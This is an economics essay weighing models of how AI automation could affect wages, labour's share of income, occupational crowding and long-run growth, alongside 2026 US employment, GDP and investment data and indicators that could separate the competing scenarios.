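Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work, that production needs no fixed factor, and that computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of computing earn what they add to output.

Suppose a unit of computing adds $2 an hour to output, and replacing a nurse at the bedside takes 15 units. The nurse then earns $30 an hour. At a wage of $31 the hospital would use the machine, and at $29 employers would compete for nurses to free computing for other uses. If the nurse can also do paperwork, the nurse should leave it to the machine, which needs only two units to do it.

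People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing a hotel receptionist would cost $20 an hour, the receptionist might earn $15. At a wage above $20, the hotel would automate the job.

Once all bottlenecks have fallen, a thousandfold increase in computing raises output almost in proportion, but the nurse still earns $30. If the computing stock is equivalent to the whole workforce, labour receives half of income. At nine times the workforce, labour receives 10%, and at 99 times, 1%. (These shares are slightly too high if some people do supplementary work.)

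Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and that of all human brains at very roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Computing capacity would have to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold to match human brains, which would take roughly 10 to 20 years if it doubled annually. If the doubling continued, labour's share would fall from half to under 1% in another seven years. But the computing a brain performs may be a poor guide to the computing needed to replace a worker, especially in physical jobs.

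Wages can rise if AI also does research. In the extended model, better technology raises the value of both an hour of computing and an hour of labour. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, each 1% increase in research raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. If that figure applies here and computing grows 30% a year, technology and wages would grow 10% a year and output 40%. Labour's share would still fall to zero, but wages would double about every seven years.

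#### Whether workers gain overall

Restrepo shows that total wages are at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly what they used to. If they earned more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So they must earn at least as much in the AI economy. The argument applies to workers as a group, so wages in particular professions can still fall.

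It also compares the new economy with one that has no computing. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

Other scarce inputs weaken the argument further. Suppose a worker in the zone produces $100 a day, of which $20 goes to rent land. If AI companies bid the rent up to $60, the worker keeps $40 instead of $80. Restrepo accepts this point but replies that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. Even if that total rises, a worker who owns no land could still end up with less.

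Thompson and colleagues also raise a political doubt. If owning AI brings overwhelming political power, the owners might change the rules so that workers earn less than they add to output. A competitive model cannot be used to answer this objection because it takes the rules as given.

They also question whether computing will become abundant enough to push labour's share close to zero. Many tasks still cost far more to automate than to leave to people, and if those costs fall slowly, companies may stop adding computing before that point. A 2024 study they cite estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks computer vision could already do, even if automation costs halved every year. General-purpose AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimate may be out of date.

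#### Gradual and sudden losses

The path to these long-run wages depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if the limit is computing power, total wages rise smoothly. Pay in a given occupation may fall for a time as AI takes over the easier tasks, but workers gradually move to harder ones.

If an occupation is a bottleneck only because AI cannot yet do the work, its high wage can fall suddenly and is not a safe long-term income. Suppose court interpreters earn $60 an hour because no machine can do their work reliably. Automation elsewhere may have raised their wage by making their work more valuable. If a new model can then do an hour of that work with $15 of computing, their wage falls to $15, and they lose the $45 premium they earned from scarcity.

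### Differences among workers

As with legally required work, a bottleneck occupation that anyone can enter pays little more than other jobs. If entry takes four years of unpaid training, pay has to be about 26% higher than in jobs that need no training to make a forty-year career worthwhile, assuming 5% interest and no tuition fees. A larger premium requires some other barrier, such as rare talent or a limit on licences.

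Barriers also affect the workers they keep out. Suppose 30% of workers hold licensed jobs, 30% hold jobs that anyone can enter, and 40% do work that AI takes over at almost no cost. All earn the same at first, and σ is 0.5. If the displaced workers cannot get licences, they all crowd into the open jobs.

| | Pay in licensed jobs | Pay in open jobs | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
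| After, with no new licences | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| After, with free entry | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With no new licences, total output more than doubles, but 70% of workers gain nothing. If σ is 0.3, their pay falls by more than 70%. This is an extreme case, since some people would retrain over time and new workers would choose different careers. But labour's share is 100% in both rows after automation, so a high labour share can hide severe inequality between workers.

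Household income depends more on owning capital as labour's share of income falls. When labour's share is 60%, a household with average wages and average capital has 1.7 times the income of one with the same wages and no capital. The ratio is 10 when the share is 10%, and 100 when it is 1%. Restrepo suggests redistributing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns widely.

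#### Shorter hours

People may also choose to work less as they get richer. Suppose hours fall 0.5% a year in an economy where steady automation would otherwise give 2% growth. After fifty years, a 40-hour week has fallen to about 31 hours, hourly pay is 2.7 times its starting level and weekly pay is 2.1 times. Output per person grows 1.5% a year instead of 2%, because human work is still the scarce input.

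Shorter hours also reduce the supply of human services. A person who works 31 hours a week earns enough to buy at most 31 hours of one-to-one service from someone on the same hourly wage. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, half the workforce could stop working without much effect on output. But only people with capital or a public income could afford to stop.

Thompson and colleagues note that once people have met their basic needs, they may seek creative or interesting work for its own sake. They might then accept low pay for it, which would make those jobs more crowded.

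### Where employment is growing now

Health care and social assistance have recently supplied most American job growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the whole economy added 116,000 jobs in 2025 while the health industry added 693,000, so employment elsewhere fell by about 577,000. UW Family Medicine's *Behind US Health Care Job Growth* attributes roughly 40% to 70% of new jobs over about six months to March 2026 to health care, excluding one unusual month.

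Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) found that employment in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. The sector has about 14% to 15% of jobs, which implies that it accounted for roughly 42% to 60% of net job growth. Employment in the sector also grew in the euro area, but less strongly.

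American hiring has since broadened somewhat. Employers added 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*, and October's gains included professional services and transport as well as health care. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%. Weak hiring with low unemployment looks more like slow growth in the number of people seeking work than like mass displacement by AI. Lower immigration is one likely reason for that slow growth.

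People who lose other jobs cannot easily move into health care. Indeed Hiring Lab points to licensing and other barriers to entry, and finds that health companies have also slowed their advertising for non-medical staff. Barriers like these produce the crowding in the example above, but they are not evidence that crowding has already lowered wages.

#### Official projections and jobs exposed to AI

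The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Employment Projections* (2026) that the American economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a 3.5% increase, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. The Bureau's *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and social assistance most new jobs* (2026) provides the industry figures.

| Industry | Change in jobs, 2025–35 | Percentage change |
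|---|---|---|
| Private health care and social assistance | +2,204,800 | +9.5% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +926,700 | +8.6% |
| Accommodation and food services | +607,400 | +4.3% |
| Construction | +410,700 | +5.0% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | +153,100 | +5.7% |
| Private education | +102,100 | +2.5% |
| Manufacturing | +72,100 | +0.6% |
| Retail | −27,500 | −0.2% |

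Health care and social assistance account for 37% of the projected new jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that 847,300 of the new jobs are for home health and personal care aides. The sector's share of employment would still rise only from about 13.6% to 14.4% in ten years.

The bureau expects some occupations exposed to AI to grow and others to shrink. It projects that office and administrative occupations will lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI, and that sales occupations will shrink by 1.4%. It also expects AI to limit demand for some jobs in art, design and the media. But it projects growth of 7.3% in computer and mathematical occupations and 34.6% for data scientists, because firms need people to develop and use the new systems. In August 2026 it introduced categories that compare occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI, though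 exposure alone does not show whether an occupation will grow or shrink.

These projections are a poor guide to an economy in which AI does most work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that productivity will keep growing as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. It warns that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster. It explains that faster productivity growth would not change its employment figures if the increase were the same in every industry. Only differences between industries would matter, as in Baumol's model, and the bureau has no data on how AI will affect those differences.

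#### The part played by ageing

The bureau attributes the projected growth in health care to an ageing population and the spread of chronic illnesses such as diabetes, but does not estimate how much each contributes. S&P Global's *Picture this* (2026) likewise identifies the baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, as the main force behind health spending. The oldest of them turned 80 in 2026, and the youngest will turn 65 in 2029.

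A rough calculation suggests that cost disease alone cannot explain the recent surge in health employment. When wages are equal across sectors, employment in a sector with slow productivity growth grows faster than employment elsewhere by (1−σ) times the gap in productivity growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the sectors' outputs. In Duernecker and colleagues' data, hospital productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity in goods or progressive services. Health employment would therefore grow 1 point a year faster than other employment if σ is 0.5, and 2 points faster if σ is zero. The actual difference in 2025 was about 3.4 points.

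At least 1.4 points must therefore have other causes. Ageing probably explains much of this, but rising incomes, backlogs of treatment after the pandemic and weak hiring in other industries may also have contributed. If ageing is the main cause, health care's share of jobs should level off once the age mix of the population stabilises. Cost disease would keep raising that share as long as productivity in health care lagged behind and σ stayed below 1.

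## How robust the equilibrium is

The steady 19% growth in Jones and Tonetti's baseline lies very close to the boundary with explosive growth. It stays finite because Φ, the strength of the feedback from growth to further growth, is 0.95 and not 1. In their model,

Φ = (p + m × s/(1−s)) / (1−ϕ)

Here a 1% larger stock of ideas makes people p% more productive and machines m% more productive, with p = 0.5 and m = 4.13. Capital's long-run share of income, s, is 36%. The parameter ϕ, which measures how past discoveries affect new ones, is −2.

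### Changing one assumption at a time

Jones and Tonetti simulate different limits to automation and two speeds of machine improvement. Most of the variations below follow from their equations, assuming 1% population growth, but do not appear in their paper.

| Change to the baseline | Φ | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19% |
| People always do 3% of tasks | – | 0.5% or less |
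| Machines eventually do every task | – | Explosive |
| σ is 0.2, not 0.3 | 0.81 | 4% |
| σ is 0.35 | 1.05 | Explosive |
| Machines improve 3 points a year faster than people, not 3.6 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Machines improve 4 points a year faster | 1.02 | Explosive |
| Ideas get harder to find more quickly (ϕ = −3) | 0.71 | 2.5% |
| Ideas get harder to find more slowly (ϕ = −1.5) | 1.14 | Explosive |

Raising σ, machine speed or ϕ by less than a tenth of its value is enough to make growth explosive. Estimates of all three are much less precise than that.

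Changing σ also changes the estimate of how fast machines have improved. At σ = 0.1, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved 2.2 percentage points a year faster than people. With that gap and the same capital share, growth would settle at about 2% a year, so very strong complementarity could keep growth at its historical rate even as the human share of tasks shrank towards zero.

Revisions to Jones and Tonetti's paper changed its baseline from explosive to finite growth. In the January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and the feedback was strong enough for growth to explode. By March the gap was 3.6 points and growth stayed finite. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. The projected gain in income per person by 2060, relative to constant growth, fell from 19% to 13%.

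A simplified version of the model helps to explain this. Suppose capital's share is already at its long-run level and the capital stock adjusts immediately. The growth rate of income per person then rises each year by a percentage equal to

population growth + (1 − 1/Φ) × growth of income per person

Starting from 2% growth, this gives the following paths.

| Φ | Growth after 50 years | What happens eventually |
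|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% | Growth settles at 4% |
| 0.95 | 3.1% | Growth settles at 19% |
| 1.05 | 3.5% | Output becomes infinite after about 240 years |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | Output becomes infinite after about 90 years |
| 2 | 9.4% | Output becomes infinite after about 70 years |

Whether Φ is slightly below or above 1 makes little difference for a century or more, although the full simulation is slower when Φ is 0.95. Whether Φ is near 1 or near 2 matters far more.

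If people keep any fraction of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the same low rate, but the smaller the fraction, the richer the economy becomes first. At σ = 0.3, income per person rises about 17-fold if people keep 3% of tasks, 80-fold if they keep 1%, and 2,200-fold if they keep 0.1%. In the 0.1% case, the economy could grow quickly for generations before anyone noticed a permanent bottleneck.

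### Growth when computing can do every task

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work and that computing grows without limit, and proves that the economy then automates every bottleneck, however much computing that takes.

Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a surgeon's work could produce $10,000 of output elsewhere. Hospitals keep employing surgeons as long as an hour of their work costs less than that. But if surgery is a bottleneck and the number of surgeons is fixed, the value of an hour of surgery rises without limit as everything else grows, so it eventually passes $10,000 or any other finite figure.

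Restrepo argues that this is compatible with the theory of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and AI should specialise in different work but doesn't always imply that both sides specialise completely. AI is like a large country trading with a small one. The large country may produce both goods because the small one can't supply enough of either.

Once the bottlenecks have fallen, output grows at the same rate as computing. If AI also does the research, growth is

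growth of computing × (1 + 1/b)

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example, where computing grew 30% a year and output 40%, b was 3. Putting all the computing into production would give only 30% growth, and putting it all into research only 10%. For people with standard (logarithmic) preferences who discount the future at 2% a year, Restrepo's formula puts the best long-run share for research at about 24%.

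This growth is very fast and can continue even if the population shrinks, but it is not explosive. The growth rate stays constant because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a constant rate, and output could grow explosively only if computing did too.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the economy spends a fixed share of output on computing, at a fixed price. If AI does no research, computing and output still grow at a constant rate. If AI research raises output per unit of computing by 10% a year, the same share of output buys 10% more new computing relative to the existing stock. If computing grew 30% this year, it then grows about 33% next year, and the rate keeps rising. Restrepo's result therefore does little to rule out explosive growth if companies can turn extra income into extra computing.

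Computing could also grow more slowly than he assumes. He cites an estimate that the world could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with 10²¹ now. Even that increase would support 30% annual growth for only about 290 years, and waste heat would limit computing on Earth long before then.

### Automation driven by data

Automation could also become complete on its own, because ordinary work produces the data that AI learns from. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a model in which each unit of a task produces data, whether a person or a machine does the work. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, quadrupling the data doubles the machine's productivity.

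They find that machines eventually take over all tasks if σ is no higher than 1/η. Since 1/η is always above 1, this includes every case in which tasks are complements (σ below 1). If automation stopped in such a case with people still doing a fifth of the tasks, machines would keep improving at the other four fifths and, because the tasks are complements, would become ever cheaper relative to workers. Meanwhile, people would keep producing data about the tasks they still did. Eventually a machine could do one of those tasks more cheaply than a person, so automation could not have stopped there.

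If σ is above 1/η, automation may remain partial because firms concentrate their machines on tasks that already have plenty of data. But if data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows whatever the value of σ.

Strong complementarity raises wages for any given set of machines because it makes human work scarce. Over time, however, it also leads the economy to produce more of the tasks that people still do, which generates the data needed to replace those people. Long-run wages stagnate when σ is below 1/η and can grow without limit when σ is above 1/η.

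Full automation takes a long time even in this model. With a fixed stock of capital, the fraction of tasks done by people falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, and reached 10% after 50 years, it would reach 5% after 100 years and 2.5% only after 200. Each halving would take the same time if the automation rate were constant. Machines could do many of the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

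The result changes again when firms can accumulate capital. Farboodi and colleagues find that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even if data have steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

The model assumes, though, that data can improve machines at every task without limit, so "inevitable" is too strong a summary. The assumption doesn't hold for work such as professional sprinting or for any task that the law reserves for people. The result is much more convincing for paperwork, driving or surgery. It shows that a lack of training data is unlikely to protect such work from automation forever, since the people doing it keep producing more data.

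### AI research that speeds itself up

In Jones and Tonetti's model, one stock of ideas improves machines of every kind, so software research cannot advance faster than research on cement, for example. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the fields separately and let progress in one raise research productivity in others.

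Two fields can then sustain an explosion together that neither could sustain alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Progress in either field alone would fade, because each round of improvement would be only 60% as large as the last. But a 1% improvement in both leads to a further 1.1% in both, then 1.21%, and so on.

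Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces infinite output within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

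The earlier rule for growth with constant income shares gives a rough idea of how fast automation would have to be. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, whereas Jones and Tonetti estimate a rate of 1.7% for American business. For growth to explode, the rate would have to keep rising past 21%.

So automating AI research can in theory be enough to cause explosive growth, but only if better software quickly leads to automation across the rest of the economy. The six-year figure is weak evidence that this will happen, because it depends on a few recent years of AI progress when companies were also rapidly increasing their spending on computing.

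Whether the equilibrium holds also depends on the choice of growth theory. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that in semi-endogenous models, in which growth depends on a growing supply of researchers, even partial automation can make growth explosive if it goes far enough in both production and research. In these models, a shortage of human researchers is the main obstacle to faster growth. If something else, such as slow experiments, holds research back, adding AI researchers would help less.

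### Tasks that change

Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's work as a measurement of past automation but doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. One objection is that research should shift towards the tasks that limit growth, because removing a bottleneck brings the highest return. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task.

Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to think the market would invest too little in automating data-poor tasks. A firm that automates such a task bears the cost, but much of the benefit from the new data goes to others. When tasks are complements, a planner would move more capital into data-poor tasks than firms do.

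Coey also argues that AI might change research itself. If it helps scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, ϕ rises, and if it helps them choose better experiments, each dollar of research produces more ideas. In the baseline, raising ϕ from −2 to about −1.86 would push Φ to 1, and a historical estimate cannot rule out a change that small.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. Machines in the existing model can already fully replace people at any task the machines can do, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that are too hard for machines in the model.

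AI might instead help people with the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. If an electrician with an AI assistant gets 2% better at the job every year, growth with incomplete automation could settle near 2% instead of 0.5%, but only if the improvement continues forever. If part of the job always takes the same amount of human time, the job becomes asymptotically stagnant, like the contract review in the earlier example.

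Firms can also redesign a product so that it no longer needs the difficult task. A builder who cannot find electricians to rewire old walls might replace the walls with factory-made panels that already contain the wiring. Wiring and the rest of the house are strong complements over a few years, but less so over fifty, when there is time to change the design of houses. Redesign acts like an increase in σ, and in the baseline an increase from 0.3 to 0.33 is enough to make growth explosive.

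*AI and Scale* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It models the automation of computer-vision work and finds that the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1 as automation proceeds. This elasticity differs from σ, which measures substitution between tasks, but the result shows that substitution need not become easier over time.

Bayesian Investor objects more simply that σ stops mattering for human work once robots can do the last tasks. The post predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, because software is no longer the main obstacle and the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. Limits such as energy would then constrain growth. If this forecast is right, most of the argument over σ is irrelevant. But the post supports it largely by extending trends in cognitive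 benchmarks to physical work, which is the most doubtful step.

### Automation that is possible but too expensive

Suppose AI can already do a job, but at a thousand times the cost of a worker, and wages stay constant.

| Yearly fall in AI's cost | Years until AI is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 19 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 0% | Never |

High costs therefore delay automation, but they can limit it permanently only if they stop falling. Even then, rising wages could close the gap, though at 2% growth a year this would take about 350 years.

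Thompson and colleagues think computing could stop growing and settle at some finite level, in which case Restrepo's result would not apply. They want future models to explain the supply of computing instead of assuming that it grows. That would be an improvement, but it could favour either side, because computing might grow faster or slower than Restrepo assumes.

Thompson and colleagues cite a computer-vision study, but a newer estimate makes a long delay look less likely. *AI and Scale* accounts for the fixed cost of training a system, which large firms can spread over more work. It projects that by 2035, 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated computer-vision work. Small firms would be slower, and much of the remaining human work might survive because each employer has too little of it to justify the cost of automation.

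### What the economic data show in 2026

US growth has not visibly accelerated. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 2.2% in the second and 3.4% in the third. The average is about 2.6%. Growth was faster a year earlier, at 3.8% in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.4% in the third, according to the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026).

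Productivity seems to be growing at an ordinary rate too. Employment rose by only about half a percent in the year to October 2026, so output per job has been growing by roughly 2% a year. This measure is crude because the periods don't match exactly and it doesn't account for changes in working hours.

The figures are also too noisy to detect the acceleration that Jones and Tonetti expect. In August, the bureau put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5%, then later raised it to 2.2%. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the total increase in growth by 2075 in the private-business version, from 2% to 2.5%. In that version, even with perfect data, no one could tell the three endings apart for 75 years.

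AI has started to prove major theorems, and its progress may be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

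AI can progress rapidly while GDP grows at an ordinary rate. Computers account for about 3% of income in American private business. If their productivity grew 20% a year instead of 10%, this would directly add about 0.3 percentage points to overall growth. A larger effect would require AI to take over many tasks outside computing, which takes time and may not have gone far yet.

Ten years of 3% or 4% growth would not settle the question either, because it would fit an ordinary technological boom, the early part of an explosion, or the long rise that precedes a permanent bottleneck. Syverson (2026) notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, raised productivity growth. Jones emphasises that none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Both can be right if each technology produced a temporary boom that offset a slowdown elsewhere.

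### Forecasts of growth

Economists disagree widely even about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated 0.7 points. The economics editor Timothy Taylor, on his blog Conversable Economist, agrees with Jones that the effect will probably be modest for a decade or two.

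| Source | Forecast or simulation |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds 0.7 points a year over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, private-business version | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer version | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite output within six years of the assumed automation |

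Only some of these are predictions. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes, and Davidson and colleagues calculate what would happen if software research were already fully automated. The dispute is not simply between economists and AI researchers. Coey describes AI researchers and chief executives as expecting large effects within decades or even years, but Davidson's co-authors include economists who use the same kind of growth model as Jones.

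The five biggest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The paper argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their spending is good evidence that they expect large gains, but they could be wrong, as were many nineteenth-century railway investors who believed in their projects and lost their money.

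### Indicators that could separate the paths

We will learn little from GDP growth for decades, so other figures may be more useful. The table compares an economy in which people always keep some essential tasks with one in which machines eventually take over all of them.

| Indicator | Recent American level | If some bottlenecks last | If all bottlenecks fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 42% in 2023 | Eventually falls towards zero | Rises towards 100% |
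| Remaining human tasks automated each year | About 1.7% | Falls to zero | Stays high until none remain |
| Pay for human services | – | Keeps up with income per person or outpaces it | Falls behind income per person |
| Computing's share of income | About 3% | Stays small | Rises towards 100% |

Capital's share of income is the easiest indicator to find in official statistics, but it can mislead for a long time. In an earlier example, automation raised capital's share at first, and more machines then lowered it. *AI and Scale* likewise projects that labour's share will fall and then recover as computer-vision systems spread. Monopoly profits and land rents also affect capital's share. A rise from 42% to 50% over the next decade would be weak evidence of full automation, but a rise to 80% would be hard to explain any other way.

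The automation rate is closer to the cause of growth. If people now do 19% of tasks, they would still do 16% after ten years at the private-business rate, but less than 13% at the computer industry's rate of 4% a year. That difference matters, but the present method, which asks a language model, could easily miss it. Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress. The exercise would be much more informative if it were repeated every year with a fixed list of tasks and people in each industry checked the answers.

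The pay of carers, electricians and teachers relative to income per person is a better test for bottlenecks than the prices of human services. The price of childcare, for example, could also rise because of stricter staffing rules or higher rents. These workers' pay should keep up with income per person in a bottleneck economy, because their work becomes scarcer. In Restrepo's economy, the cost of replacing them with computing limits their pay, so it falls behind even if it continues to rise.

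Computing's share of income could give the clearest signal, because it would have to rise far above the 3% or 4% where it has stayed for decades. In Restrepo's model, once all bottlenecks were gone, a share of 3% would grow to half of all income in about 13 years if computing grew 30% a year. Computing's earnings are a better signal than investment, which can rise for years on expectations alone.

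These indicators measure how quickly bottlenecks are disappearing, but the long-run outcome depends on the last ones left, which today's averages barely reflect. Tracking a few hard tasks directly may be more useful. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep work such as rewiring renovated buildings for at least several decades, while Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of their examples that growth requires. A robot that could rewire an old house more cheaply than an electrician would be better evidence of who is right than another ten years of GDP figures.
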